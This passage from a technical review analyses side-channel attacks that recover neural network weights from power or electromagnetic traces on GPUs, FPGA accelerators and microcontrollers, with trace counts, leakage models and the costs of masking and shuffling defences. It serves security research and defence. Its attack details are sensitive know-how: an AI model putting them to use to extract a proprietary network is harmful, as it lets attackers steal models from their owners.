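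Weight signs are hard to recover when a layer's inputs are never negative, as happens straight after ReLU. If the attacker gets the sign of every weight in a kernel wrong, every partial sum has the wrong sign but the right magnitude. The sign bit flips in both the old and new sums, so the Hamming distance between them stays the same. At the first weight, where the old sum is zero, the distance changes by the same amount on every image with a non-zero input, which doesn't affect the correlation either.

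Flipping all the signs adds 1 to the Hamming weight when the original sum is positive and subtracts 1 when it is negative. In a kernel with both positive and negative weights, later sums can be positive for some images and negative for others, so the change isn't fixed at every step, contrary to what Qaiss and colleagues say. The ambiguity under the Hamming weight is therefore less complete than they suggest.

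Inputs of exactly zero help only slightly, because a weight's sign makes no difference when its input is zero. Even with thousands of added zeros, the predictions for w and −w had a correlation above 0.998.

An attacker can correct the signs in other ways. In the final layer, each kernel produces the score for one class, so a kernel with flipped signs makes the network get that class consistently wrong. The attacker can spot this with a few labelled images per class. In earlier layers, a flipped kernel gives the next layer the wrong inputs, which lowers the correlations there. The attacker can try both signs and keep the one that gives higher correlations in the next layer.

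A different statistical method could avoid some of the ambiguity. *Guess My Weight* used a template attack, which first records the signal for each Hamming weight on a device with known network weights, then scores candidates by how well the measured signal fits those templates. Because the templates include the signal's absolute level, they should help distinguish two candidates whose predictions differ by a constant one bit. They wouldn't help with the Hamming distance after the first step, where the two predictions are identical.

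The attack recovered a 32-bit floating-point weight exactly, with a success rate of 99% at 171 traces and 100% from 263. The target was much easier than a GPU. The weight was the first in a tiny network on a 7.37 MHz microcontroller, so there was no earlier sum for rounding to affect. The researchers also recorded the 50,000 training traces on the same board they attacked.

### Less variety in deeper layers

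A weight's effect on the signal is easiest to identify when its input varies a lot. A trained classifier gradually discards detail, since it should label photographs of different dogs "dog". The inputs to its deeper layers therefore vary less than the original images, and ReLU sets many of them to zero.

This may explain why, in the small network, errors fell quickly in the third and fifth convolutional layers but slowly in the second and fourth as the number of traces increased. The third and fifth layers come right after max pooling, which keeps the largest value from each 2×2 block. That value is less likely to be zero after ReLU than the others in the block, so these layers probably receive more varied inputs. Errors also fell slowly in the first dense layer, which adds up 2,048 products per node.

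Networks with random weights are a poor test of how well the attack works on deep layers. Qaiss and colleagues attacked two versions of the network with random weights, using 10,000 traces and random inputs. In both, every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards. The same attack correctly recovered weights in much deeper layers of the trained network.

In one version, the weights were uniformly distributed between −5 and 5, as in BarraCUDA. From the fourth layer, the outputs exceeded 65,504, the largest number FP16 can hold. This matches a rough calculation. If batch normalisation doesn't rescale the values, each layer after the first multiplies their typical size by 35 to 50, from about 9 after the first layer to 300, 10,000 and then 500,000. The other version used PyTorch's default random weights, which are much smaller, and its outputs shrank towards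 zero. In both versions, the deeper layers received almost the same inputs for every image.

Random images also worked poorly on the trained network. They gave the most errors in nearly every layer, and the gap was largest in the deeper ones. Photographs worked better, probably because the network responds to them in more varied ways. Photographs that the network mostly misclassified were less useful from the fifth layer onwards. To get enough images, the experiments used CIFAR-5M, which contains 5 million images that resemble those in CIFAR-10.

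The attacker can also choose which position to target. A convolutional kernel uses the same weights at every position, but the inputs may be nearly constant at one position and vary widely at another. For each weight, Qaiss and colleagues used the layers recovered so far to compute the inputs at every position, then picked the position with the most distinct values. On VGG-11, a larger network with 11 layers, the attack failed with a fixed position even at 40,000 traces but succeeded with positions chosen this way.

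A dense layer doesn't offer this choice, because each weight has only one input. If that input is zero for every image, the weight never affects a sum, so no number of traces will reveal it. But a wrong value for that weight doesn't change the copy's output either, as long as the input stays zero in normal use. This explains how the VGG-11 copy reached full accuracy despite many wrong weights in a dense layer.

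### An exact copy and a working copy

An exact copy of the small network proved out of reach. The first layer was easy, but several deeper layers still contained errors at 150,000 traces. A copy with the same accuracy was much easier:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Original accuracy | Traces needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 8 | about 550,000 | 84.45% | about 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 92.78% | about 20,000 |
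| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | 92.59% | more than 200,000 |

For the small network, accuracy dropped again at 6,000 and 7,000 traces because the attack had flipped the signs of a kernel in the last layer, and correcting the signs removed the drop.

Copies can work well despite wrong weights because many of the errors cancel out or disappear. If the correct output and the copy's output are both negative, ReLU turns both into zero. Rounding removes other errors. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a 576-weight kernel by a single ULP, more than 80% of the later partial sums matched the originals again within a few steps. FP16 rounding therefore makes exact weights harder to find but less important.

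A small error in an FP16 weight usually vanishes before it affects the later weights, so an attacker can rarely use a bad fit in those weights to detect the error and go back to try another candidate.

An attacker may also want a copy to design adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Copies made from 5,000 traces were about as useful for this as the original network.

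Even without noise and with 200,000 traces, the attack on ResNet-18 failed in the second-to-last layer. That run took about 2,400 GPU hours, which the team priced at just over $5,000. The attacker can still keep the recovered layers and train only the rest, which takes fewer labelled images than training from scratch. They can identify the first failed layer because the best candidate's lead over the others drops sharply there.

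Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. The number does seem to increase with depth, but the rate is unclear. In VGG-11, layers two through five needed about 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 traces. If the number had kept doubling with each layer, the eleventh would have needed more than 300,000, yet 20,000 were enough to match the accuracy of the whole network. The comparison across networks uses only two measured values and one lower bound. Extending the trend from the two measured values would put ResNet-18 at about 2 million traces, but ResNet-18 also has shortcut connections between layers that VGG-11 lacks, so depth isn't the only difference.

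### Adding noise

The team then added random noise to the traces of the small network. With a standard deviation of 4, on a scale where one bit flip counts as 1, getting a working copy took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With a standard deviation of 8 it took about 400,000, and at 16, 800,000 weren't enough. Choosing among positions reduced the effect of the noise.

Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential too, but these three figures don't establish that. Doubling the noise from 4 to 8 only doubled the number of traces, and the figure for 16 is a lower bound. For a single weight, the correlation formula predicts that doubling strong noise quadruples the number of traces needed.

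These noise levels are far below the 850 the team estimated for BarraCUDA's measurements. Scaling up from the result at noise level 4 with the correlation formula suggests that a working copy of the small network would need about 7 billion traces. BarraCUDA's trace collection took 10 days, and if that yielded 20 million traces, collecting 7 billion would take about ten years. The estimate is rough because the formula applies to one weight at a time and doesn't account for errors that spread between layers.

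The test on a trained EfficientNet-B0, with 12.24 million traces at this noise level, confirms that the problem is severe. Even with a choice of positions, the attack found exact values for only about a third of the first layer's weights and 5 of the 288 weights (1.74%) in the second layer. On the small network, it found 38.3% of the first layer's weights.

These percentages count only exact matches, so they may understate how well the attack works. Many of the wrong guesses in the first layer could be very close to the true weight, which would do little harm. But the near-total failure in the second layer suggests that at least some errors were large enough to corrupt that layer's inputs.

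### Do deeper layers need more traces?

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expected deeper layers to need the same number of traces because their attack "does not make assumptions about layers' inputs". Computing power would then be the main obstacle to copying a whole network. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues still give computing power as the main reason extracting every layer remains difficult.

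The chip performs the same kind of register update in every layer, so one bit flip should leak about as strongly in the tenth layer as in the first. However, correlation analysis also requires the inputs to vary and the attacker to know them. In trained networks, it is harder to get enough variation in the inputs to deeper layers, and recovery errors make those inputs harder to know.

BarraCUDA's experiment used two layers, random weights and the true values of earlier weights, so it couldn't have revealed most of this. In Qaiss and colleagues' version of the network, the second layer also has only nine weights per kernel, so its sums stay short. Even under these conditions, the simulated attack's success rate was about nine percentage points lower in the second layer than in the first.

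The simulation is unnecessarily pessimistic in one respect, because it uses a single position for each weight, even when it picks the best one, while a real trace contains leakage from many. Combining several positions, as *Kraken* did, could considerably reduce the number of traces needed. In the small network, the first two layers apply each kernel at 1,024 positions, the next two at 256 and the last two convolutional layers at 64, while the dense layers have only one position per weight. Combining positions would therefore help least in the deeper layers, so it probably wouldn't close the gap between early and late layers.

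### What carries over to INT8

Qaiss and colleagues suggest that integer networks might be easier to attack but leave the question to future work. The rounding collisions would disappear, because INT8 sums are exact.

The sign ambiguity would largely disappear too, because two's complement changes many bits when a number changes sign. With inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 5, a first weight of 3 gives sums with Hamming weights of 2, 2, 2 and 4, while a first weight of −3 gives 31, 30, 31 and 29. The correlation between the two series is −0.87, so the attacker can easily tell them apart even though all the inputs are positive.

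The exponent ambiguity is worse in INT8, because first weights such as 3 and 6 tie exactly. *Kraken* (Horvath et al.) recommends using the first two weights and their partial sums together.

The loss of variety in deeper layers is not caused by rounding inside the sum, so it should affect INT8 networks as well. Quantisation may make it worse, because after ReLU a signed INT8 input has at most 128 possible values, and many small positive values become zero. Some of these zeros would help an attacker who needs them to isolate one of the four weights in a dot product, but the input to that weight must still vary.

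Errors would persist within a kernel instead of being rounded away. This makes them easier to notice, so going back to try another candidate could be worthwhile. Small errors can still disappear at the end of the layer, when the network rounds its outputs to INT8 again for the next layer.

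## 8-bit multiply-accumulate units on FPGAs and other processors

On a GPU, the compiled code determines which register holds each partial sum, while in a dedicated accelerator the wiring does. The wiring also determines how many unknown weights enter each partial sum, which value the sum replaces, and how many other sums change at the same moment. Researchers often study such accelerators on FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the user can configure.

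### Systolic arrays and adder trees

A systolic array is a grid of identical processing elements that pass numbers to their neighbours at every clock cycle. Each element has a multiplier, an adder and a few registers. In the weight-stationary version, which is similar to the design of Google's TPU chips, each element keeps one weight. It multiplies that weight by the input from the left, adds the product to the partial sum from above, and passes the input to the right and the new sum down.

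A partial sum therefore moves down the column instead of staying in one accumulator. Each element's register holds the same stage of the sum for each successive set of inputs. The table shows a column with weights 3, −2 and 4, which receives the inputs (5, 1, 2) and then (2, 3, 1).

| Element | Weight | Sum for (5, 1, 2) | Sum for (2, 3, 1) | Bits that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
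| Middle | −2 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom | 4 | 21 | 4 | 2 |

A GPU accumulator would go from 0 to 15, then 13, then 21, whereas the middle element's register goes from 13 to 0. The attacker has to predict both numbers, which depend on the weight they are guessing. They can still work down the column one weight at a time, with 256 candidates for each.

An adder tree is much harder to attack. In a tree that adds eight products, four adders each combine two products, two more combine the results, and a last one produces the total. If the circuit writes only this total to a register, each write depends on eight weights, or 64 unknown bits. Each result of the IDP.4A instruction on the Orin Nano similarly depends on four weights, or 32 unknown bits. But designers sometimes put registers between the levels of the tree so that it can run at a higher clock speed. The registers after the first level would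 hold sums of only two products, which leaves 65,536 candidate pairs of weights.

Weights with fewer bits also make the search easier. In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky mention an earlier attack by Dubey and colleagues on an FPGA accelerator with an adder tree and one-bit weights. Eight such weights have 256 possible combinations, the same as the number of possible values for a single INT8 weight.

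### Recovering weights from a systolic array

Before attacking an array, Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues measured a single 8-bit processing element on an FPGA and found leakage from the register that stores the intermediate sum. Their attack, presented at a conference in 2020, then recovered weights from a 3×3 array, according to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026). The attack ran several correlation analyses in sequence to reduce the noise from the other elements. *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues, 2021) continued the conference work.

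Li and colleagues built two INT8 arrays on an FPGA running at 1.5 MHz, one with a single column of three elements and the other with three such columns. In the single-column array, the first weight was the hardest to find because doubling it shifts both the old and new products, so the number of bit flips barely changes. The correct value, 120, ranked only about 50th among the candidates.

To get around this, the team kept the 50 best candidates for the first weight. For each candidate, they tried all 256 values of the second weight and kept the best one, then did the same for the third weight. This takes about 26,000 correlations, compared with 16.8 million for testing every combination of three weights. The attack recovered all three weights with 20,000 traces.

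The 3×3 array was much more resistant. Even with 460,000 traces, the same attack recovered only the three weights in the right-hand column. It also failed on the other two columns when the team simulated traces without noise, so collecting more traces wouldn't have helped.

Several registers depend on the same input at once. When an input reaches the top element of the middle column, the element adds it to a partial sum. In the next cycle, that sum moves down to the middle row while the input moves right to the next column. Two registers therefore change based on the same input, and the numbers of bit flips in them had a correlation of 0.29. An attacker who models only one of these registers gets a misleading signal from the other.

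The right-hand column's weights were the easiest to recover, probably because inputs stop there. Li and colleagues used this to recover the weights of the whole array. They loaded the right-hand column's weights onto a device they controlled, set all the others to zero, and ran it on the same inputs. Subtracting these traces from the originals removed the right-hand column's contribution, which let them recover the middle column. They then subtracted the middle column's contribution as well and recovered the left one. No column needed more than 40,000 traces from the target, but the attack also needs two traces from the controlled device for each target trace.

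The choice of leakage model mattered more here than on Nvidia's GPUs, where both the Hamming weight and the Hamming distance worked. On the 3×3 array, attacks using the Hamming weight recovered none of the network's weights, not even those in the right-hand column.

### One sum among many

If n registers change at once, independently and by about the same amount, an attacker who predicts only one of them gets 1/√n of the correlation that predicting all of them would give, and so needs about n times as many traces. An attacker can always overcome this dilution by collecting more traces.

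A January 2026 study by Brosch and colleagues examined a design whose registers are not independent. They call it a vector-multiplication unit, but it has no adder tree. Each processing element computes one node of a dense layer and keeps its partial sum in its own 32-bit register. At each step, all the elements receive the same 8-bit input and multiply it by different 8-bit weights.

On a Tensor Core, 16 results share a weight, so an attacker can predict them together. Here the elements share an input instead, and predicting them together would mean guessing all their weights at once. Their signals also rise and fall together, because a zero input changes no sum and a large one changes most of them by a lot.

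Brosch and colleagues first simulated the unit 10,000 times for each number of elements, without noise. They described the average correlation for the true weight with a formula,

ρ = a·e^(−b·n) + c

where a, b and c depend on how many products the elements have already added up. For the eighth product, they are 0.482, 0.507 and 0.393. The table compares this formula with the 1/√n rule.

| Elements | Correlation if independent | Traces needed if independent | Correlation with a shared input |
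|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 4 times as many | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 8 times as many | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 16 times as many | 0.39 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 32 times as many | 0.39 |

The formula is unreliable for very small units. For a single element it gives 0.68, but a noiseless signal from one element must have a correlation of 1 with the correct prediction.

With a shared input, the correlation stops falling at about 0.39. BarraCUDA recovered FP16 weights with a much lower correlation, estimated at about 0.0024, but in the simulation wrong candidates still overtook the true weight at about 15 elements, and at about ten for the first product.

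The shared input seems to explain the lower limit on the correlation better than the width of the register, which Brosch and colleagues propose because it restricts the number of possible signals. If the elements were independent, the correlation would keep falling whatever the width. As the number of elements grows, the total signal approaches the average number of flips that a given input causes across all possible weights. The signal then mostly reflects the inputs, which the attacker already knows. The true weight's predictions still correlate with this average, but so do those of many other candidates, some more strongly.

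The team also built the unit on an FPGA running at 1 MHz and varied the number of elements. Even with one element, they couldn't recover the first weight from the first product, because loading the next input affected the traces more than the register update did. So they guessed the first two weights together from the change between the first and second partial sums. About 20,000 traces were enough to identify the correct pair, but even with 100,000 traces its correlation was only slightly higher than that of the best wrong pair, at 0.79 compared with 0.77.

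With eight elements, the attack failed at 100,000 traces. It also failed when the team targeted the eighth product and assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights. Results for a layer of trained weights were similar.

The study used 100,000 traces for every width, so it doesn't show how the number of traces needed grows with width. Random noise lowers the correlation of every candidate by the same factor, so with enough traces the ranking should approach the one from the noiseless simulation. More traces might therefore have been enough for eight elements, but they probably wouldn't help for 15 or more.

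Brosch and colleagues also express the limit as a signal-to-noise ratio, with an attack needing at least 0.045 on average. This can't be a general rule, because at the noise level that Qaiss and colleagues estimated for BarraCUDA, the ratio for one FP16 sum is about 0.000006, and their simulated attack still recovered most of the first layer's weights. The threshold makes sense only when the noise comes from elements that share the attacker's input.

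The study concludes that running many elements in parallel protects the weights against attacks that measure a chip's total power use. This is plausible if the attacker has no second device, but Li and colleagues overcame the same kind of interference by subtracting the columns they had already recovered. Their method might not work on Brosch and colleagues' unit, because it has no easy column to start with. An attacker could also use a small probe that picks up only a few elements. Based on the FPGA results, Brosch and colleagues say the probe should capture no more than four.

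BarraCUDA may show how much measuring close to the chip helps. Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from its dense layer even though all 512 nodes received the same inputs.

### An encrypted commercial accelerator

The arrays above were small circuits that researchers designed themselves. In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration*, Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a state-of-the-art commercial accelerator was also vulnerable. They chose the DPU, which AMD-Xilinx supplies for its FPGAs as an encrypted design, so buyers can use it without seeing how it works.

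Much of the work therefore went into learning what the accelerator does at each moment. The team used its electromagnetic emission to work out how it divides up the inputs, how many channels and pixels it processes in parallel, and in what order it processes them. An attacker needs this information to predict any partial sum.

The team also recovered kernel weights from the first two layers, but Brosch and colleagues report that this worked only for kernels with one input channel and one output channel, and with all inputs but one set to zero. These conditions remove both of the difficulties described above. The zeros leave a single unknown product in the sum that the attacker predicts, and with only one output channel, no other kernel processes the same input. Ordinary layers have many channels, so the result falls far short of recovering a typical network.

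Later work has made it easier to learn an accelerator's structure. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) targets accelerators generated by FINN, a framework that builds a custom FPGA circuit for a given network. The attack uses a sensor circuit on the same FPGA as the accelerator, so it doesn't require physical access to the chip. Such a sensor is a realistic threat where several customers share an FPGA in a data centre.

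Lomet and colleagues built eight versions of an accelerator for recognising handwritten digits, with four degrees of parallelism and either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. They recorded 800 traces from each version, trained a classifier on 640 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the parallelism and precision from a single trace with more than 95% accuracy, and made no mistakes when they averaged four traces. It only had to choose among eight versions it had already seen, which is easier than identifying an unfamiliar design. They didn't try to recover any weights, but an attacker could identify the design this way as a first step towards recovering them.

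### Quantised networks in OpenVINO

OpenVINO is a toolkit for running trained networks, mostly on Intel chips. In their 2024 study, Jap and colleagues simulated the leakage rather than measuring it on one of these chips. They ran preliminary tests on several unnamed boards to see how unevenly the bits of a value leak, and used the results to choose the simulation's settings.

They targeted the product of an 8-bit weight and a known input. An instruction such as IDP.4A never stores this product separately. For biases, they targeted the addition and assumed the attacker already knew the layer's weights.

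They repeated the attack 250 times with random weights and 250 times with random biases, using 100,000 simulated traces each time. They then simulated recovering GoogleNet v1, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters and an original accuracy of 62.36%.

| Leakage across bits | Attacker's model | Exact weights | Average weight error | Exact biases | Average bias error | Copy's accuracy |
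|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly even | Hamming weight | 80.7% | 1.86 | 29.6% | 0.19 | 61.36% |
| Uneven | Hamming weight | 33.5% | 1.04 | 7.6% | 26,014.7 | 0.10% |
| Uneven | Correct value for each bit | 46.7% | 2 | 100% | 0 | 59.29% |

Jap and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs a good leakage model. The errors suggest that the quality of the leakage model matters mainly for the biases. Of the three copies, the one with the smallest average weight error was 0.10% accurate, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Its biases were off by about 26,000 on average, more than any single INT8 product can contribute to a sum.

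The last row shows that a copy can work well even if more than half of its weights are slightly wrong. It's unclear why knowing exactly how each bit leaks gave fewer exact weights than using the Hamming weight did in the first row. The team notes the drop but doesn't explain it.

### One weight on a Cortex-M4

The template attack in *Guess My Weight* (October 2026) ran on a Cortex-M4, a small Arm processor core that runs a network one operation at a time. Its 99% success rate at 171 traces can't be compared directly with the 300,000 traces per INT8 weight on the Orin Nano, because the two figures measure different things.

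The Cortex-M4 attack targeted a single product before accumulation, so it didn't depend on any earlier weights. The signal was also unusually clear because the firmware didn't use the chip's floating-point unit and instead ran each multiplication as a long series of integer instructions. The product affected the power use at several points during that series, and the attack combined five of them.

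The candidates that were hard to rule out also differed from those in the FP16 attack on a GPU, where the values closest to the true weight are usually the hardest. In one run, the 1,024 closest 32-bit values had all fallen behind the true weight after seven traces. The last wrong candidate to fall behind, after 446 traces, was the true weight divided by 256, which has the same fraction bits.

The counts also depend on how each team defines success. The 99% figure comes from 100 repetitions on random selections from the same 5,000 traces, all for one weight. The Orin Nano figure of 300,000 is an average over many weights. The count of 171 excludes the 50,000 template traces, though an attacker could reuse the templates for other values of that weight. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, describe such attacks as highly dependent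 on the platform and note that the attacks rest on different assumptions about the attacker.

Noise probably accounts for most of the difference between the Cortex-M4 and a GPU. At the five points used in the Cortex-M4 attack, the signal's correlation with the Hamming weight of the product was between 0.74 and 0.93 in magnitude, compared with about 0.0024 for BarraCUDA's FP16 attack. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so going from 0.8 to 0.0024 would multiply it by about 110,000, from 171 to 19 million. This is close to the 20 million needed to recover the hardest FP16 parameters, although the match is partly luck because the rule is only accurate for small correlations.

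## Protecting the accumulator with masking, shuffling and bias initialisation

A defence can randomise the values in the accumulator, randomise their timing, or make the signal harder to measure. Horvath and colleagues suggest all three in *BarraCUDA* but don't test any of them on a GPU, so most measurements of these defences come from FPGAs and microcontrollers.

### Splitting a sum into random shares

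Masking replaces each secret value with random numbers that add up to it. For an INT8 convolution, the code can draw a fresh random 32-bit number A for each weight w and use two shares, A and w − A. All arithmetic wraps around at 2^32, as it already does in a 32-bit register. The code keeps a separate accumulator for each share. The real partial sum is the total of the two accumulators, which the code never computes.

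The table shows one update with an input of 5. It uses modulo 256 to keep the numbers small.

| | Real value | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old sum | 100 | 200 | 156 |
| Weight | 3 | 90 | 169 |
| Weight × 5 | 15 | 194 | 77 |
| New sum | 115 | 138 | 233 |

The two shares in each row add up to the real value, after subtracting 256 where necessary. In the next inference, the weight's shares might be 17 and 242, and both accumulators would hold different numbers. An attacker who guesses the correct weight still predicts the change from 100 to 115, but neither accumulator changes that way.

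Starting a single accumulator at a random number and then adding the real products would make its Hamming weight unpredictable, but the number of bits flipped by each addition would still depend on the product. For example, adding 3 to a random number flips three bits on average, while adding 4 flips two. An attacker could correlate these averages with the signal. Splitting the weight also hides the amount added each time.

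The code must also avoid overwriting one share with the other, because the lowest bit would then flip exactly when the real sum is odd. On a GPU the compiler assigns the registers, so a developer would have to check the machine code for such overwrites.

Masking the sum itself takes fairly little computation, because each share needs only ordinary multiplications and additions. Wraparound doesn't corrupt the result, since real INT8 sums are far too small to overflow 32 bits. On Nvidia's GPUs, however, the computation would still more than double, because IDP.4A accepts only 8-bit weights and the shares have 32 bits. Processing each share one byte at a time would take eight instructions instead of one. A network with 5 million weights would also need 20 megabytes of random numbers per inference.

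### ReLU, rescaling and FP16

ReLU depends on the sign of the sum, which neither share reveals. In the table, the new sum is positive, but both of its shares have a top bit of 1, which would make them negative in two's complement. To find the sign without adding the shares, the processor must compute the carries bit by bit and mask each one.

Rescaling the sum to INT8 for the next layer causes a similar problem. Halving the old shares, 200 and 156, gives 100 and 78, which add up to 178 instead of 50. The error is 128, half of the 256 that the wraparound had removed. Before comparing or shifting anything, a masked design therefore usually converts the sum into Boolean shares, which give the real value when combined with exclusive-or. Each output needs these steps only once, so they add proportionally less computation to a node with 784 weights than to a kernel with nine.

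In FP16, rounding prevents the sum from being split exactly into two shares. Suppose the sum is 1.25 and the random share is 1,000. The other share should be −998.75, but FP16 values of that size are 0.5 apart, so it rounds to −999 and the shares add up to 1. A smaller random share would lose less precision but also hide less, and FP16 numbers don't wrap around, so no choice of random share hides all sums equally well. A developer could convert the layer to integers, or mask every logic operation inside the floating-point adder, including the exponent comparison, the shift and the rounding. The second option would add overhead to every addition, not just the ReLU.

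### What masked accelerators cost

In *MaskedNet* (2019), Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu protected the one-bit-weight FPGA accelerator that they had also attacked. Their design splits the inputs instead of the weights. This works when every weight is +1 or −1, because multiplying a random number by either leaves it just as random. It would work less well for INT8, where multiplying by a weight of 2 always gives an even number.

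The team found that the simplest way of splitting an input, subtracting a random number between 0 and 255 without a modulus, leaks information about the input through the sign bit. The result is positive about 75% of the time for inputs above 128, compared with 25% for inputs below 128. To hide the sign, they computed it with circuits designed to use the same power for a 0 and a 1, but they could still tell the two apart with a statistical test after 40,000 traces.

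An attack succeeded with 200 traces when the random numbers were switched off, but failed with 100,000 when they were on. A second-order attack, which squares the traces to combine the leakage of both shares, succeeded against the masked accelerator with about 3,700. Masking therefore increased the number of traces an attacker needed by a factor of less than 20.

The FPGA board had very little noise, and masking becomes more effective as noise increases. With two shares, the number of traces an attacker needs grows with roughly the fourth power of the noise instead of the square. When the signal is weak, with correlation ρ, masking multiplies that number by roughly 1/ρ². The correlation estimated for BarraCUDA's FP16 attack is 0.0024, which would make the factor about 170,000. An INT8 accumulator with an equally weak signal could therefore gain far more from masking than the FPGA did.

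Two later designs avoid the sign leak altogether. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) breaks every addition into logic gates and uses Boolean shares throughout. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changes the network so that its sums wrap around at 2^15, with the upper half of the range representing negative numbers. This lowered accuracy by 0.27 percentage points on handwritten digits and 0.77 on CIFAR-10. With a modulus of 2^13, the error rate on the digits was about 36% because the sums no longer fit. In an INT8 network, a 32-bit accumulator is already wide enough for the sums.

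The table compares each design with its unprotected version. Lookup tables are an FPGA's basic logic blocks, and flip-flops store single bits.

| Design | Lookup tables | Flip-flops | Clock cycles | Test for first-order leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* | 2.7× | 1.8× | 2.3× | Attack failed at 100,000 traces |
| Boolean design, Dubey and colleagues | 4.8× | 6.7× | 1.03× | No weight leakage found in 2 million traces |
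| *ModuloNET* | 3.1× | 4.5× | 1.00× | None found in 2 million traces |

*MaskedNet* processes the two shares one after the other, while the other designs use more hardware to avoid slowing down. The difference between the last two rows would be larger if they covered only the additions. Dubey and colleagues estimate that a 15-bit adder with Boolean masking takes 716 lookup tables, while arithmetic shares need only one extra adder, which takes 5 to 10 lookup tables. In the complete design, the activation function, output layer, conversions between share types and random number generators offset most of that saving.

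*ModuloNET* tested leakage only on a version with 64 nodes per hidden layer instead of 1,024, because a full inference took 1.9 seconds at the low clock speed used for measuring. Both later designs also need extra registers to stop glitches, which happen when signals reach a gate at slightly different times. During a glitch, the gate's output can briefly depend on both shares together. An adder without these registers showed leakage after around 270,000 traces. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that later research broke a masked design like *ModuloNET* through heat-induced leakage.

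Dubey and colleagues argue that a defence for a small three-layer network only needs to withstand a few million traces, since an attacker could steal the network anyway with a mathematical attack. That attack uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and needs about 3 million queries. The argument doesn't apply to networks too large for the mathematical attack.

All three designs use one-bit weights. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) lists a later masked accelerator for fixed-point arithmetic, which is closer to INT8. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) reports that masking in software makes inference two to five times slower. Alternatives with less overhead may not be secure. *Double Strike* (2026), for example, reports breaking defences based on approximate arithmetic.

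### Shuffling the products

Shuffling adds the same products in a new random order for each inference. Batina and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2018. A kernel with nine weights has 362,880 (9!) possible orders, and one with 27 has about 10^28.

These numbers overstate the protection, because the attacker doesn't have to guess the whole order. Any given product comes first in one ninth of the traces. If the attacker looks only at the first step, the correlation falls to about a ninth, so they need about 81 times as many traces. In general, spreading an operation over p positions multiplies the number of traces needed by p².

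Starting at a random weight and wrapping around at the end gives only nine possible orders, but each product still has a one-in-nine chance of coming first. Dubey and colleagues shuffled the nodes of a layer this way, adding only 16 lookup tables and 10 flip-flops to their masked design. With 1,024 nodes, the p² rule implies that an attack needs about a million times as many traces. But an attacker who works out the starting point used in a trace knows the whole order.

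The attacker can also add up the measurements from all p positions. The total then always includes the target product, along with the noise from every position. The correlation falls by a factor of only √p, so the number of traces needed grows by a factor of p instead of p². For nine weights, the attack needs 9 times as many traces instead of 81, and for 1,024 nodes it needs about a thousand times as many instead of a million.

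Adding measurements works best when the processor stores each product separately. In an accumulator, shuffling also changes the sum the processor adds each product to, so the same product flips different bits each time. The attacker can predict only the average number of flips, so shuffling should be somewhat more effective for partial sums.

On the GPUs, the effect of shuffling would also depend on the instruction. Rearranging the four products within one IDP.4A doesn't change the value the GPU writes, which is only their total, so the code would have to shuffle whole groups or change which weights share a group. In FP16, shuffling can also change the result. Adding 0.003 to 8 twice gives 8, but adding the two 0.003s first and then 8 gives 8.0078125. A shuffled FP16 network could therefore give slightly different outputs for the same image.

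Puškáč and colleagues tested shuffling on a Cortex-M4 running a tiny 32-bit floating-point network with seven inputs. Their attack, which targeted the individual products, recovered a weight from a few hundred traces without shuffling but failed even with 50,000 when shuffling was used. Shuffling made inference only 4% to 10% slower.

This is a better result than the p² rule predicts. With seven positions, the rule should multiply the few hundred traces needed by 49, to perhaps 10,000 to 25,000. An attack that adds up the seven multiplications, which are clearly visible in the traces, should need even fewer. The team didn't try this and left other ways of processing the traces to future work.

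They also report that the sign of the weight still leaked, and suspect this happened because most of the other values in the computation were positive. If so, the attack might return a positive sign for any weight. Their reported examples can't rule this out because both weights, 1.43 and 0.99, are positive.

The shuffling routine can leak as well. The standard method, the Fisher-Yates algorithm, repeatedly picks a random position by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder. Ganesan and colleagues showed that the division leaks enough to reconstruct the shuffled order. Puškáč and colleagues therefore disguise the numbers in the division with secret multipliers, which they then remove using only doubling, addition and subtraction. They argue that this routine is secure, but they tested attacks only on the weights, not on the shuffle.

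Another solution is to shuffle in hardware, as in *BlackJack* (2023). In one test, an attacker tried to copy a handwritten-digit network that was 92.9% accurate. The copy made from the weights recovered under shuffling was 11.7% accurate, hardly better than guessing among ten digits.

### Starting at the bias

Horvath and colleagues designed one defence specifically for convolution, and it adds almost no overhead. It starts the accumulator at the bias instead of zero, so the first partial sum is b + w_1·x_1, and in FP16 the attacker has to guess 32 bits at once instead of 16.

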